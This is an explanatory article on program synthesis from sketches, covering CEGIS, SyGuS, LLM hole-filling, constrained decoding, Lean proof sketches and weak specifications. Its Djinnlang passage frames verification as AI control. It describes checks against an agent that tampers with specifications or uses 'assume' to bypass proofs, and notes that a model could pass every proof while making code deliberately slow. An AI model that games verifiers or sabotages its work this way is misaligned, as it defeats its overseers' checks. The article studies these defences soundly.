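The largest of these early tests was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that scrambles blocks of 128 bits in a series of rounds. Solar-Lezama and colleagues copied the official definition almost directly into code to serve as the reference program. Fast implementations replace most of the steps in a round with table lookups. A programmer building the tables by hand has to use some unfamiliar algebra to work out a formula for their entries, then write a separate program to generate them.

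The sketch describes how a round combines the lookups and leaves the four tables blank. Each table has 256 entries of 32 bits, for a total of 32,768 unknown bits. As in the addition example, each input constrains only a few entries, and the loop ran for 655 iterations. The solver spent 791 seconds finding fillings and 3,942 seconds checking them, about 79 minutes in total. The last ten checks were so much harder than the others that the team switched to a different SAT solver for them.

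The synthesized code encrypted 50,000 blocks in 21.3 milliseconds, about 8% longer than the 19.7 milliseconds taken by the hand-tuned version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The reference program took almost 20 seconds.

### Against general-purpose solvers

An alternative to CEGIS is to use a solver for *quantified Boolean formulas* (QBF), which accepts formulas with two quantifiers directly. Solar-Lezama gave four of his problems to two winners of the annual QBF competition, 2clsQ (2006) and Quantor (2008).

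| Problem | SKETCH | 2clsQ | Quantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.1 s | 94 s | 0.15 s |
| Doubly linked list | 2.6 s | over 20 min | 3.4 s |
| Integer problem | 25 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| Parity of a word | 257 s | over 20 min | out of memory |

Quantor kept up on the two easy problems but not on the harder ones. SKETCH could also solve the parity problem in 11 seconds with another SAT solver. Solar-Lezama doesn't expect CEGIS to win on arbitrary quantified formulas. CEGIS does well here because a few inputs usually determine the completion of a sketch, which isn't guaranteed for arbitrary formulas. Four problems are a small sample, and the two competing solvers are now old.

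### Grammars instead of sketches

In *syntax-guided synthesis* (SyGuS), a standard problem format that many tools use, the user supplies a logical specification and a grammar of permitted expressions. The grammar serves as a generator, and often no other part of the program is fixed.

Torlak's slides describe three ways of searching such a space. One is to use a solver that treats the missing parts as unknowns, as in SKETCH. *Stochastic search* makes random changes to a program, and is more likely to keep a change if the new program gives correct outputs on the collected inputs. *Enumerative search* builds every expression in order of size until one fits.

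Torlak's example of enumeration again uses the specification x × 4, with a grammar containing 0, 1, 2, x and left shifts. The program `0` gives the right answer on the input 0, so it is the first proposal. The checker returns the counterexample 1, for which the output must be 4. None of the single symbols works on both inputs, but `x << 2` does.

To save time, the search keeps only one program from each group that gives the same outputs on all the collected inputs. The expression `1 << 1` always equals `2`, so the search can drop it. It can also treat `x << x` and `x << 1` as duplicates while the only collected inputs are x = 0 and x = 1, because the two expressions first differ at x = 2.

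The standard solvers need a logical definition of every operation in the grammar, and defining all of a modern programming language this way is not practical. Hinnerichs, Swinkels and colleagues argue in *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) that this requirement has kept the field close to a few well-studied subjects, such as integer arithmetic and text.

Their own solver, BART, uses constraints on how a program is written, which it can apply without knowing what the operations do. A user can forbid multiplication by 1, for instance, or require every program to use its input. On six tasks, such constraints removed up to 99% of the possible programs, and BART listed the remaining ones 100 to 1,000 times faster. The tasks measured how quickly BART could list programs, which is only part of solving a synthesis problem.

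### Adding holes to another language

SKETCH has its own programming language. Rosette, which Bodik and Torlak presented in an early form in 2012, lets people add holes to languages they design. It extends Racket, a language many people use to build other languages.

The language designer first writes an interpreter, a program that runs code in the new language. A hole in that code is a named symbol without a value. Adding 1 + 2 still gives 3, but adding 1 to a hole gives the expression "1 + hole". By the end of the run, these expressions form a formula that a solver can handle.

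In one example, a function returns −1 if its argument is less than z, 1 if it is greater, and 0 if they are equal. If z is a hole and the function must return the sign of any number, the solver has to choose 0. In the early version, holes could stand only for numbers or true-or-false values. That version solved the matrix-transpose formula in 9 seconds, close to the best time in Bodik and Torlak's comparison. They estimated that building a lightweight synthesizer for a new language would take about a semester.

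### Protocols and recursive functions

Recent systems fill holes with whole expressions, and there may be infinitely many candidates. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025) presents PolySemist, which completes sketches of distributed protocols, the rules by which separate computers coordinate their work. The user writes the sketch in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems.

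Many different expressions have the same effect. For example, a condition p means the same as "p and p", "p and p and p", and so on. PolySemist groups expressions that are equivalent for the problem at hand and tries only one from each group. If there are finitely many groups, the search always ends, even when the sketch has no completion. All of the paper's test problems had finitely many groups, and PolySemist outperformed earlier tools on them.

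*Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) presents Cataclyst, which completes functions that call themselves. cvc5, a leading SyGuS solver, cannot do this. Cataclyst is designed for specifications that combine "for every" with "there is", such as the rule that one list is a prefix of another only if appending some third list to the first gives the second. The user supplies the properties, one or more sketches, a grammar for the holes and a limit on the size of each filling. The user also names a quantity, such as the length of a list, that must shrink with every recursive call, which guarantees that the function stops.

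In one example, the user wants a function that inserts x into a list xs. The body of the sketch has five holes:

```
(if h1 h2 (cons h3 (insert h4 h5)))
```

If the condition h1 is true, the function returns h2. Otherwise it calls itself with h4 and h5, and `cons` puts h3 at the front of the result. Suppose Cataclyst fills h1 with a test for an empty list and h2 with the empty list itself. Inserting 0 into an empty list then returns an empty list instead of a list containing 0.

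Ordinary CEGIS would add this input to its collection. Cataclyst instead checks which holes the program used on the failing input. The function stopped before reaching h3, h4 or h5, so changing those can't fix the failure, and the tool rules out every completion with the same h1 and h2. It also fills the holes one at a time and backtracks as soon as it reaches a forbidden combination. In a sketch with 20 holes, if the first two values are forbidden together, it backtracks without trying any values for the other 18.

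Egolf and Tripakis tested Cataclyst on 60 problems, with a 15-minute limit for each. It solved 59, compared with 50 for a version that didn't learn from counterexamples in this way. A theorem prover confirmed 39 of the solutions automatically, and the researchers proved the other 20 with some manual help. The functions are short. One that inserts a value into a binary search tree has 13 holes, and Cataclyst took about 50 seconds to fill them.

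Two existing tools, Contata and Vampire, together solved 30 of the problems. Egolf and Tripakis acknowledge that the comparison favours Cataclyst because neither tool can use a sketch. They did not test language models.

They also altered the 60 problems to exclude the known solutions. Cataclyst correctly reported that 54 had no completion within the size limit, but it ran out of time on the other six. The version that didn't learn from counterexamples did so for 27. A user who gets this result can raise the size limit, change the sketch, or look for a contradiction among the properties.

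## Filling the holes with a language model

A solver works only from the constraints on a hole. If a programmer renamed the variables and deleted every comment in the sketch for isolating the rightmost 0-bit, SKETCH would still return 0 and 1. A language model can use the names and comments too. If the line `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)` has the comment "isolate the rightmost 0-bit", a model whose training data included the trick can probably supply both constants without testing any inputs. A language model can also fill holes that a solver couldn't search, such as the plain-language descriptions in ANPL.

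The programmer gives up some guarantees in exchange. SKETCH can establish that no constant within its limits makes `x + ??` double x, whereas ten wrong constants from a model rule out only those ten. The model could write out an argument that no constant works, but someone would have to check it. CEGIS also never proposes the same filling twice, while a model may keep returning the same wrong answer.

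The solver can't change the fixed part of the sketch. A model usually can, because it receives the sketch as text and returns new text. For the bit-isolation sketch, it might well return `~x & (x + 1)`, the usual form of the trick. That program is correct, but it replaces the sketch's `x + ??` on the left with `x`. The change is harmless here because `x + 0` equals `x`. In a longer program, the programmer would have to work out whether each such change is harmless.

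A careful procedure for using a model as the filler has five steps:

1. Give the model the sketch, along with what it needs to know about each hole, such as the type of value that belongs there.
2. Where possible, restrict the output to text that the hole permits.
3. Confirm that the fixed part is intact and that no holes remain.
4. Run the checker on the completed program.
5. If either check fails, send the error or counterexample to the model and try again, up to a set limit.

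The easiest way to protect the fixed part is to ask the model only for the contents of the holes and have an ordinary program insert them. An answer can still change the program's structure without altering any character of the fixed part. For example, if a model filled the first hole of the bit-isolation sketch with `0) | (x`, the line would begin `~(x + 0) | (x) &`. The inserting program therefore has to parse each answer and confirm that it is a single expression.

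Coding agents edit whole files, so the check has to come afterwards. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) describe a thorough check in *Djinnlang*. In their system, the programmer writes only a specification. A translator turns it into a file of stubs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and an agent fills in the missing code and proofs. When the agent has finished, the tool regenerates the specification from the programmer's original, so tampering with the Dafny copy has no effect. It then requires every stub to appear word for word in the agent's file, apart from the body. Finally, it searches the file for four strings that could let the agent bypass a proof, such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.

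### Rejecting tokens that lead nowhere

A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws one. *Constrained decoding* adds a test to this loop. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a completion engine to check whether the text so far plus the new token could still be extended into a valid program. If it could, the system keeps the token; otherwise it sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. A normal compiler can't do this because it is built to check finished programs and would reject almost every partial one.

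In the bit-isolation sketch, where each hole takes a constant from 0 to 15, the engine would reject the letter `y` after `x + `. It would accept `1`, then `4` but not `7`, since 17 is out of range. It would also accept 14 and 15 as the two constants, although that pair fails on the input 1. The constraint only keeps the answer within what the generator allows, so the checker still has to test whether the answer is correct.

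Checking grammar alone catches few of the errors that models make in ordinary code. In the tests by Mündler and colleagues, only 6% of the programs that failed to compile had a grammatical error. The other 94% broke the rules about types. In one of their examples, a partial TypeScript program converts some text to a number called `num` and then continues with `parseInt(num`. The model CodeLlama 34B would continue with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile, because `parseInt` expects text and `num` is a number.

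To reject that continuation without blocking the program altogether, the engine must check whether `num` can still be converted to text. It searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. The operation `.toString` leads from "number" to a function that returns text, and calling that function leads to text. The engine therefore permits `.toString()`, which CodeLlama used to complete the program correctly.

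Mündler and colleagues tried this on six models with between 2 and 34 billion parameters, using two standard sets of short programming problems. When the models wrote functions from a description, type constraints cut the number of programs that didn't compile by an average of 75% on one set and 52% on the other. Perfect enforcement of grammar would have cut it by 9% and 5%. The share of correct programs rose much less, by about 3.5% in relative terms. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, that share rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on the first set, because most of its wrong programs already compiled without the constraints. The gain was larger, 37% on average, when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile.

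The system doesn't cover all of TypeScript. The researchers therefore kept every program that compiled without help and regenerated only the others under the constraint, so their figures measure a second attempt at failed programs. The guarantee applies only if the model finishes the program. In one case, the engine steered CodeLlama away from a function that didn't exist, and the model then kept adding calls to the same line and never finished. The constraint made generation take 39% longer on one set of problems and 52% longer on the other. The method also needs the model's probabilities at every step, which someone who can only send prompts to a company's server may not have.

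Types don't determine which names exist. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, study programs that refer to undeclared variables or nonexistent database columns. When they let a model write any column name in a set of 90 database queries, all 90 named a column that didn't exist. Their system keeps a list of valid names and updates it as the model writes. If the model has declared three memory buffers, a later hole for a buffer accepts only those three names. Without this restriction, such a hole allowed 32,451 different first tokens in one example.

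On their database tests, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%, and the system produced text 11% to 18% more slowly than one that enforced only grammar. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this makes whole programs correct. The model still chooses the algorithm, and it can choose a bad one even if every name in the program exists.

### Telling the model what a hole expects

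A constraint removes wrong answers but gives the model no help in finding the right one. Often the model fails because it has never seen the definitions that the answer depends on. Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, give the example of a small painting program in which the user stamps emoji onto a grid. The programmer has written this much:

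```
# Update the EmojiPaint app model based on an action #
let update: (Model, Action) -> Model = ??
```

This is a *typed hole*, one that accepts only expressions of a stated type. The type requires a function that takes the program's current state (a `Model`) and something the user did (an `Action`), and returns a new state. The definitions of `Model` and `Action` are in another file. Without them, GPT-4 made up a plausible set of actions that didn't match the real ones.

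Blinn and colleagues work in Hazel, a programming environment that can compute the expected type of any hole, even in an unfinished program. Their assistant looks up the definitions of `Model` and `Action`, then the definitions of any types those mention, such as `Grid` and `Emoji`, and so on until only basic types remain. It also lists, without their code, up to ten existing values and functions that could help produce the required type, such as `clearGrid`, which takes a grid and returns a grid. The assistant adds all of this to the prompt, inserts the model's answer into the sketch, and sends any syntax or type errors back to the model for at most two rounds of correction.

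The researchers wrote five small new applications, so that no model could have memorised them, and left the `update` function of each as a hole. GPT-4 filled each hole 20 times under every condition. The researchers then repeated the experiment in TypeScript, in which GPT-4 was much more proficient than in Hazel. The table gives the average percentage of unit tests passed, before and after the correction rounds.

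| Added to the prompt | Hazel, first answer | Hazel, corrected | TypeScript, first answer | TypeScript, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Functions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Type definitions only | 12 | 34 | 53 | 63 |
| Types and functions | 48 | 76 | 73 | 80 |
| Code found by text similarity | 10 | 18 | 15 | 23 |
| All the application's code | 54 | 79 | 70 | 76 |

The list of functions and the error messages helped a great deal, especially in Hazel, but only when the type definitions were also included. Searching the code for similar text did badly, mainly because it kept finding a fragment of a to-do list application that also contained the words "Model" and "Action". Looking up definitions from the hole's type found the right ones because the lookup follows the program's own rules about which name refers to what.

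Supplying types and functions together worked about as well as supplying all the code, and added roughly a third less text. The applications were tiny, and the difference in length would be far greater in a real project. StarCoder2, a smaller model, improved from 1% to 23%, but the list of functions made it worse on two applications because the model used functions that had a suitable type but were irrelevant to the task. Both models are old, and a current coding agent can open the relevant files itself, so looking up types, which once determined whether a model succeeded, probably now just saves the agent some searching.

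GPT-4 occasionally returned code that still contained `??`. The researchers suspect that it was imitating the example sketches in its prompt.

### Models against solvers

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared GPT-5 and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that runs on a single graphics processor with the best solver they could find for each of four kinds of problem. Two of the four tests used sketches, with PolySemist as the solver for distributed protocols and Cataclyst for recursive functions. A third used SyGuS problems, which supplied at most a grammar and no partly written program. The last required building a whole controller, a machine that reacts to inputs indefinitely, from logical rules about its behaviour over time.

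| Problem | Number | Solver | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol sketches | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| SyGuS problems | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Controllers | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |

The controller row gives each model's higher score from two output formats. The solver's total in that row includes 42 controllers that the independent check couldn't finish verifying in time. The models did worst on controllers, which they had to write in full without a sketch, but controllers differ from the other problems in too many other ways to attribute the low scores to the missing sketch.

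Each method had the same time limit, ten minutes per problem or fifteen for recursive functions, but the other conditions differed greatly. The solvers ran on ordinary processors, two of them on a laptop chip, while Qwen ran on a powerful graphics processor. GPT-5 had only one try at each problem. Qwen could answer as often as time allowed, but Egolf and colleagues sent it the same prompt every time, without counterexamples or its earlier answers. They left out this feedback, which most people would use, because they wanted to measure what a model can do alone. Stronger models have appeared since, and a new comparison could easily give different results.

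Without feedback, Qwen often repeated itself. Of its 16,824 answers to the protocol problems, 7,326 were distinct. For one recursive function, it gave 516 answers but only two distinct programs, both wrong. Cataclyst solved all three of the recursive-function problems that Qwen failed, so hundreds of failures from a model are poor evidence that a sketch has no completion. The comparison doesn't test whether models can recognise an impossible problem. For the SyGuS and controller tests, Egolf and colleagues used only problems known to have a solution. In the controller tests, they did this to avoid confusing the models.

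Qwen also gave 5,063 answers to the protocol problems that filled holes with expressions the grammar didn't allow. GPT-5's answers always followed the grammar. When the researchers removed the grammar from both the prompt and the check, GPT-5's score rose from 136 to 149 and Qwen's from 102 to 133. A narrow grammar usually speeds up a solver, but it gave these models another requirement to meet.

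For the recursive functions, the models received both the sketch and the grammar, but nobody checked whether their programs fitted either. Any program that passed the search for counterexamples counted as a success. The tie at 41 is therefore in the number of correct functions, which could include programs that ignore the sketch.

Solvers and models tended to fail on different problems. The two models together solved 17 protocol sketches that PolySemist couldn't, and PolySemist solved 16 that neither model could, so running all three would have solved 157 of the 171. Egolf and colleagues recommend running solvers and models side by side. They also point to an earlier system by Li, Parsert and Polgreen, which uses a model's suggestions to decide which expressions a solver should try first. In tests by Li and colleagues, the combination beat either the solver or GPT-3.5 alone.

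### When the model writes the sketch

In all of these experiments, a person or a benchmark supplied the sketch. In *Sketch-and-Verify*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) have the model write it. They want to improve repeated sampling, which means asking a model for many programs and choosing one. If the model tends to use one strategy, a hundred samples may be much the same program with different variable names.

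Their method first prompts the model to name several different strategies, such as "hash map lookup" or "dynamic programming". The model then writes a sketch with four to eight holes for each strategy and fills each sketch several times. For every third filling, the prompt includes the previous one and an instruction to produce something different, which discourages the kind of repetition seen in Qwen. The system runs all the completed programs on 50 inputs, groups those that give identical outputs, and returns the shortest program from the largest group.

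Jiang and colleagues focus on 19 short Python problems that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, supposedly failed on its first attempt, although their results show it solving three of them with a single answer. The model solved 15 when it filled ten sketches ten times each, and 10 when it produced 100 ordinary samples. But only the sketch results went through a vote that grouped programs by output. When the researchers applied the same vote to the ordinary samples, the model solved 13. The remaining difference of two problems out of 19 could easily be chance, and on the full set of 164 problems, ordinary samples with voting did slightly better than sketches, 92.7% to 92.1%.

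| Model | Single answer | 100 samples with voting | 10 sketches, 10 fillings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Flash | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Pro | 17 | 17 | 16 |

On these 19 problems, the two stronger models in the table did worse with sketches than with a single answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a strong model's first strategy is usually right, and that asking for alternatives replaces it with lower-confidence strategies. On the full set, Pro solved one more problem with sketches than with a single answer, and Flash scored the same either way. Flash also solved more of the hard problems with a single answer than Flash Lite did with a hundred sketched programs, at about one twenty-fifth of the cost. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend their method only to people who can't use a better model.

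Sketches still have a purpose as models improve, even though *Sketch-and-Verify* uses them to make a weak model try more than one idea. No person chose the strategy there, and nobody cares which one succeeds. The prompt tells the model "Do NOT change the overall structure", but the system never compares the finished program with its sketch, because a correct program that departs from the sketch serves this purpose just as well.

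A programmer who writes the sketch has usually decided something about the program and wants that decision kept. A stronger model may find a working program without being told how, but it may choose a different plan from the programmer's, and test scores don't record that difference. The protocol experiment comes closest to measuring it. GPT-5 solved 149 problems when it could use any expression and 136 when it had to obey the grammar, so this particular restriction led to roughly 13 fewer solutions. Whether the restriction is worth that loss depends on why someone imposed it. A grammar written only to speed up a solver is no longer useful once a model fills the holes, but a grammar that keeps a protocol simple enough to review is still useful.

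If a model's own plans are better, insisting on the human plan may make the program worse, much as Flash did worse when steered away from its first choice. The programmer can then specify only the decisions that matter to them.

### Proof sketches

Mathematicians use the same division of labour when they state the main steps of a proof and leave the details for later. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the word `sorry` marks a missing proof. This sketch shows that if a is at most b, then a² is at most b²:

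```
theorem sq_le (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a * a ≤ b * b := by
  have h1 : a * a ≤ a * b := by sorry
  have h2 : a * b ≤ b * b := by sorry
  exact Nat.le_trans h1 h2
```

The author chose a × b as the intermediate quantity. The last line joins the two steps, and the filler has to prove each of them. Both hold because multiplying both sides of an inequality by the same natural number preserves it. Lean then checks every step with its kernel, a small program that decides whether a proof is valid, so the filler can be a language model or an automated prover and doesn't have to be trustworthy.

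Proof sketches have an advantage over most program sketches because each hole comes with its own exact specification. A filler can prove `h1` and have it checked before anyone looks at `h2`. In the bit-isolation sketch, whether a constant is right for one hole depends on the constant in the other. Which proof the filler finds also matters little, since any valid proof establishes the same step. But the author can still write a false step, such as a × a ≤ a. A model will fail to prove it, and the author can't tell from the failure alone whether the step is false or just hard.

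*CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 proof problems drawn from textbook exercises in applied mathematics, uses a procedure that closely follows the five steps. The system finds the first `sorry`, prompts the model for that proof only, inserts the answer, and runs Lean on the file up to that point. The model gets up to 32 rounds of repair for each gap. A problem counts as solved only if every gap is filled, the whole file passes Lean, and further checks confirm the file's integrity.

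Other researchers collect gaps that people have left in real work. *SorryDB* (2026) collects 5,663 of them from 78 Lean projects and tests a range of provers on 1,000 of the most recent. The provers complemented one another, much as the solvers and models did for Egolf and colleagues. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes 500 unproved statements from projects that verify software. It keeps the surrounding files with each statement because the proofs depend on definitions found only in that project. A model filling these gaps needs context, as GPT-4 did with the painting program.

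Henniger and colleagues used current models to fill gaps in code and proofs together. Their specification for finding the largest number in a list has two lines. The result must be in the list, and every number in the list must be at most the result. From this the translator produces an empty function and several claims to prove, including that the function's output meets the specification. Another claim is that the specification allows only one answer. In symbols, with q(x, o) meaning that output o is acceptable for input x, the model has to prove:

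q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) → o₁ = o₂

for every valid input x. If a specification allowed two outputs for the same input, this proof would be impossible and Dafny would not accept the program. The model therefore can't exploit a loose specification, although the programmer may still have specified the wrong thing.

Henniger and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 specifications for three programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Each model worked as a coding agent that could run the verifier and correct its mistakes, and both completed all 256 stubs. Astra also completed the 2,106 stubs of the Djinnlang translator, using 1.4 billion tokens over several days. While drafting the translator's specification, the researchers found four mistakes in it because a claim couldn't be proved.

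Astra wrote the three programs in 33 minutes at an estimated cost of $47, while Claude took 21 hours and $1,026. The results were equally correct, but on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's final program needed 0.13 seconds and Astra's needed 47.8. Djinnlang's specifications cover only what a program outputs, so they leave its speed up to the model. Henniger and colleagues describe their method as a form of *AI control*, getting useful work from a model that might be trying to cause harm. They acknowledge that such a model could still write a program that passes every proof but is deliberately slow on certain inputs.

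## Checking a completed program

After CEGIS has collected the inputs 0, 1 and 3, the 4-bit sketch for isolating the rightmost 0-bit still has three possible completions. Only one of them is correct on all 16 inputs.

| Filling (a, b) | Completed program | Inputs on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | `~x & (x + 1)` | none |
| (8, 9) | `~(x + 8) & (x + 9)` | 7 and 15 |
| (8, 1) | `~(x + 8) & (x + 1)` | 7 to 14 |

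Adding 8 to a 4-bit word flips only its leftmost bit. The program with (8, 9) therefore looks for the rightmost 0 in a word whose leftmost bit has been flipped, which affects the result only when the other three bits are all 1. The program with (8, 1) flips the bit in only one of the two places and gives the wrong result for half the inputs.

A checker can run a program on selected inputs, cover every input up to some limit, or prove that the program is right on all inputs, so what a pass means depends on the method.

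### Tests

A passed test shows that the program gave the right output on one input. It is weaker evidence about other inputs when failures are rare. Ten random tests would miss the error in (8, 1) only about 0.1% of the time, but would miss the error in (8, 9) about 25% of the time.

Longer words make the second error much harder to find. The 32-bit counterpart of (8, 9) adds 2³¹ in one place and 2³¹ + 1 in the other, and it fails only on the two inputs, out of roughly 4.3 billion, whose last 31 bits are all 1. A million random tests would have about a 0.05% chance of including one of them, and reaching a 50% chance would take about 1.5 billion tests.

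A careful tester would try obvious special cases rather than random inputs, and one of these, a word made entirely of 1s, exposes this error immediately. CEGIS would find the error without anyone having to think of that case.

A programmer can also leave the assertions in the finished program, where they check every input the program receives. Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that this slows the program and catches errors only when they occur.

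### Every input up to a limit

When SKETCH's solver proves that a program has no counterexample among the 4.3 billion 32-bit words, that is as strong a result as running the program on all of them. Solar-Lezama calls the guarantees for such programs absolute, because the solver has covered every value a fixed-width word can take.

Integers have no largest value, but in Solar-Lezama's tests SKETCH checked most integer programs only on inputs from 0 to 8, and a few tutorial examples on inputs from 0 to 32. Larger limits were impractical because the solver stored integers in a form that grew quickly with their range. If the task were to count the decimal digits of a number, a program that always returned 1 would pass the check on 0 to 8.

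Solar-Lezama reports that the programs that were right from 0 to 8 were also right in general, but he had to check this by hand. For linked data structures, SKETCH checked every sequence of operations up to a certain length. This test is demanding, but a queue could still fail on a longer sequence.

His version of Karatsuba's multiplication algorithm had an even smaller limit than the earlier 12-bit one. SKETCH checked it on numbers with four digits of two bits each, which makes 256 possible numbers and 65,536 pairs. The algorithm splits each number into a high part and a low part, so that x = x₁b + x₀ and y = y₁b + y₀, where b is the base. Ordinary multiplication needs four products of these parts. Karatsuba's method needs three, because of this identity:

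x₁y₀ + x₀y₁ = x₁y₁ + x₀y₀ − (x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀)

The article that presents the sketch also prints the finished formula:

(b² + b)x₁y₁ + b(x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀) + (b + 1)x₀y₀

The plus sign before the formula's middle term should be a minus. For 12 × 34 in base 10, the three terms are 330, 10 and 88. Adding them all, as printed, gives 428, but subtracting the 10 gives the correct product, 408.

SKETCH checked only the code, so it could not catch the mistake in the formula that someone typed into the article. A quick test could also miss it, because the middle term is zero if either number has two equal digits. For example, the printed formula gives the right answer for 11 × 34.

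### Proof for all inputs

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Cataclyst, Egolf and Tripakis's tool for recursive functions, first searches for a counterexample to a program and, if it finds none, passes the program to a theorem prover. The prover either proves the program correct or returns "unknown". Cataclyst returns the program in both cases, so a user who wants a guarantee has to check the prover's result, because "unknown" means only that the search found no counterexample.

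A completed proof of this kind establishes that, for every permitted input, the program stops and its output meets the specification. This holds only if the verifier works properly and the proof's assumptions are true. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which has models fix real software issues and prove their fixes correct, states two such assumptions, that the axioms behind the proof are sound and that the verified version of the code matches the patch that runs. The researchers support both by running the code, testing it on unusual inputs and having auditors look for flaws. A panel of language models also audits the specifications, and the researchers call its verdicts "evidence rather than proof".

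A proof also covers only what the specification states. *AxDafny* (2026) presents an agent that writes programs and proofs in Dafny. The agent produced 52 verified solutions on 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers compiled these to Python and ran the original tests, 6 passed, 44 exceeded the time limit, 2 ran out of memory, and none failed because of a wrong answer.

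Language models have become much better at producing such proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and tested models on several thousand of them. Each task left holes for the code and its proof, and a model usually had five attempts and received error messages between attempts. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean.

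These figures count a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9% of the Verus tasks and 17.9% of the Lean tasks, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Newer systems do better, at least in Dafny. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny verified 725 of 782 existing programs (92.7%), and the two models that Henniger and colleagues tested completed every stub they received. As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more whether the specification matches what the person wanted.

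### Specifications that allow too much

The obvious specification for sorting a list, that the output be in order, leaves out most of the task. The table shows which outputs different specifications allow for the input 3, 1, 3.

| What the specification requires | A wrong output it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | the empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values | 1, 1, 3 |
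| Each value also occurs as often as in the input | none |

A program that always returns the empty list meets the first specification, and a verifier would accept a proof that it does. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their own collection that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost a condition when a model translated them from another language, and people had written others incompletely.

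Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements two lists share. It required that every element of the result be in both lists and that the result have no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but the empty list satisfies both conditions. An automated test found the gap. The repair added the requirement that every element in both lists be in the result.

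Adding an example to a specification doesn't always rule out programs the user didn't intend. For the list-insertion function of Egolf and Tripakis, the specification requires that insertion not remove any existing element, and that inserting 3 into the list 1, 2 give 1, 2, 3. A program that puts the new element at the end of the list meets both requirements. If the user wanted to keep the list in order, the program is wrong, because inserting 1 into 2, 3 gives 2, 3, 1.

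A controller can sometimes satisfy a specification about behaviour over time by getting stuck. A typical rule for the controllers that Egolf and colleagues asked models to build might require every request to eventually get a reply. Such rules apply only to endless runs, so a controller can avoid breaking them by reaching a state with no next step. To prevent this, the researchers had the checker also confirm that the controller always has a next step.

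In some systems, the proof barely uses the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 5.3% stated any condition on the program's output, and 1.9% stated one that referred to the separate specification.

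For the rest, Dafny had proved properties such as termination. The tests inside each file added nothing to the proof, because Dafny assumes during verification that these tests will pass and checks them only when the program runs. Most of the programs were correct, and 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's standard tests, but the high verification rate was not evidence of their correctness. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a condition written directly into the program can be meaningful even if it never mentions the specification. The 1.9% figure may therefore be too strict, but even 5.3% is very low for programs described as verified.

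### Finding out what a specification allows

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a specification may be enough to verify one program and still admit others that are wrong. The specification therefore needs tests too, even when the proof succeeds.

Lahiri describes a way to test specifications before any program exists, using example inputs with their correct outputs. On these examples, a specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct output and *complete* if it rejects wrong outputs made by altering the correct ones.

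Suppose a programmer specifies that the result of the bit-isolation task contains exactly one 1, in a position where x has a 0. When x is 1111, which has no 0, the correct result is 0000. The specification rejects this result because it contains no 1, so the specification is unsound. It is also incomplete, because when x is 0011 it accepts both the correct result, 0100, and 1000, which marks the leftmost 0 instead of the rightmost.

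For the input 0011, this specification rejects 14 of the 15 wrong outputs. Its score on randomly altered outputs would therefore be high, even though the programmer forgot to say which 0 they wanted. For this reason, Lahiri wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and models really make. Someone also has to supply the correct examples that the method needs.

If several completions pass the checks so far, a tool can list them by excluding each one it finds and solving again. It can then look for an input on which their outputs differ and ask the person for the right output. In the bit-isolation example, asking about 0010 wouldn't help, because all three remaining programs return 0001. For 0111, the correct program returns 1000 and the other two return 0000, so the person's answer rules out both incorrect programs.

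TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, does this with programs written by a language model. It generates several candidate programs and some tests, and shows the user the tests on which the candidates differ. If the user asks for "the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder may show a test in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder removes every program that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

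The questions help only if the candidates differ. If a model misreads the request the same way every time, no input will distinguish the programs it writes. The person answering must also know the right output. That is easy for a 4-bit word, but nobody can work out the AES encryption of a block of text in their head. For a cipher, a slow reference program is a much better source of answers.

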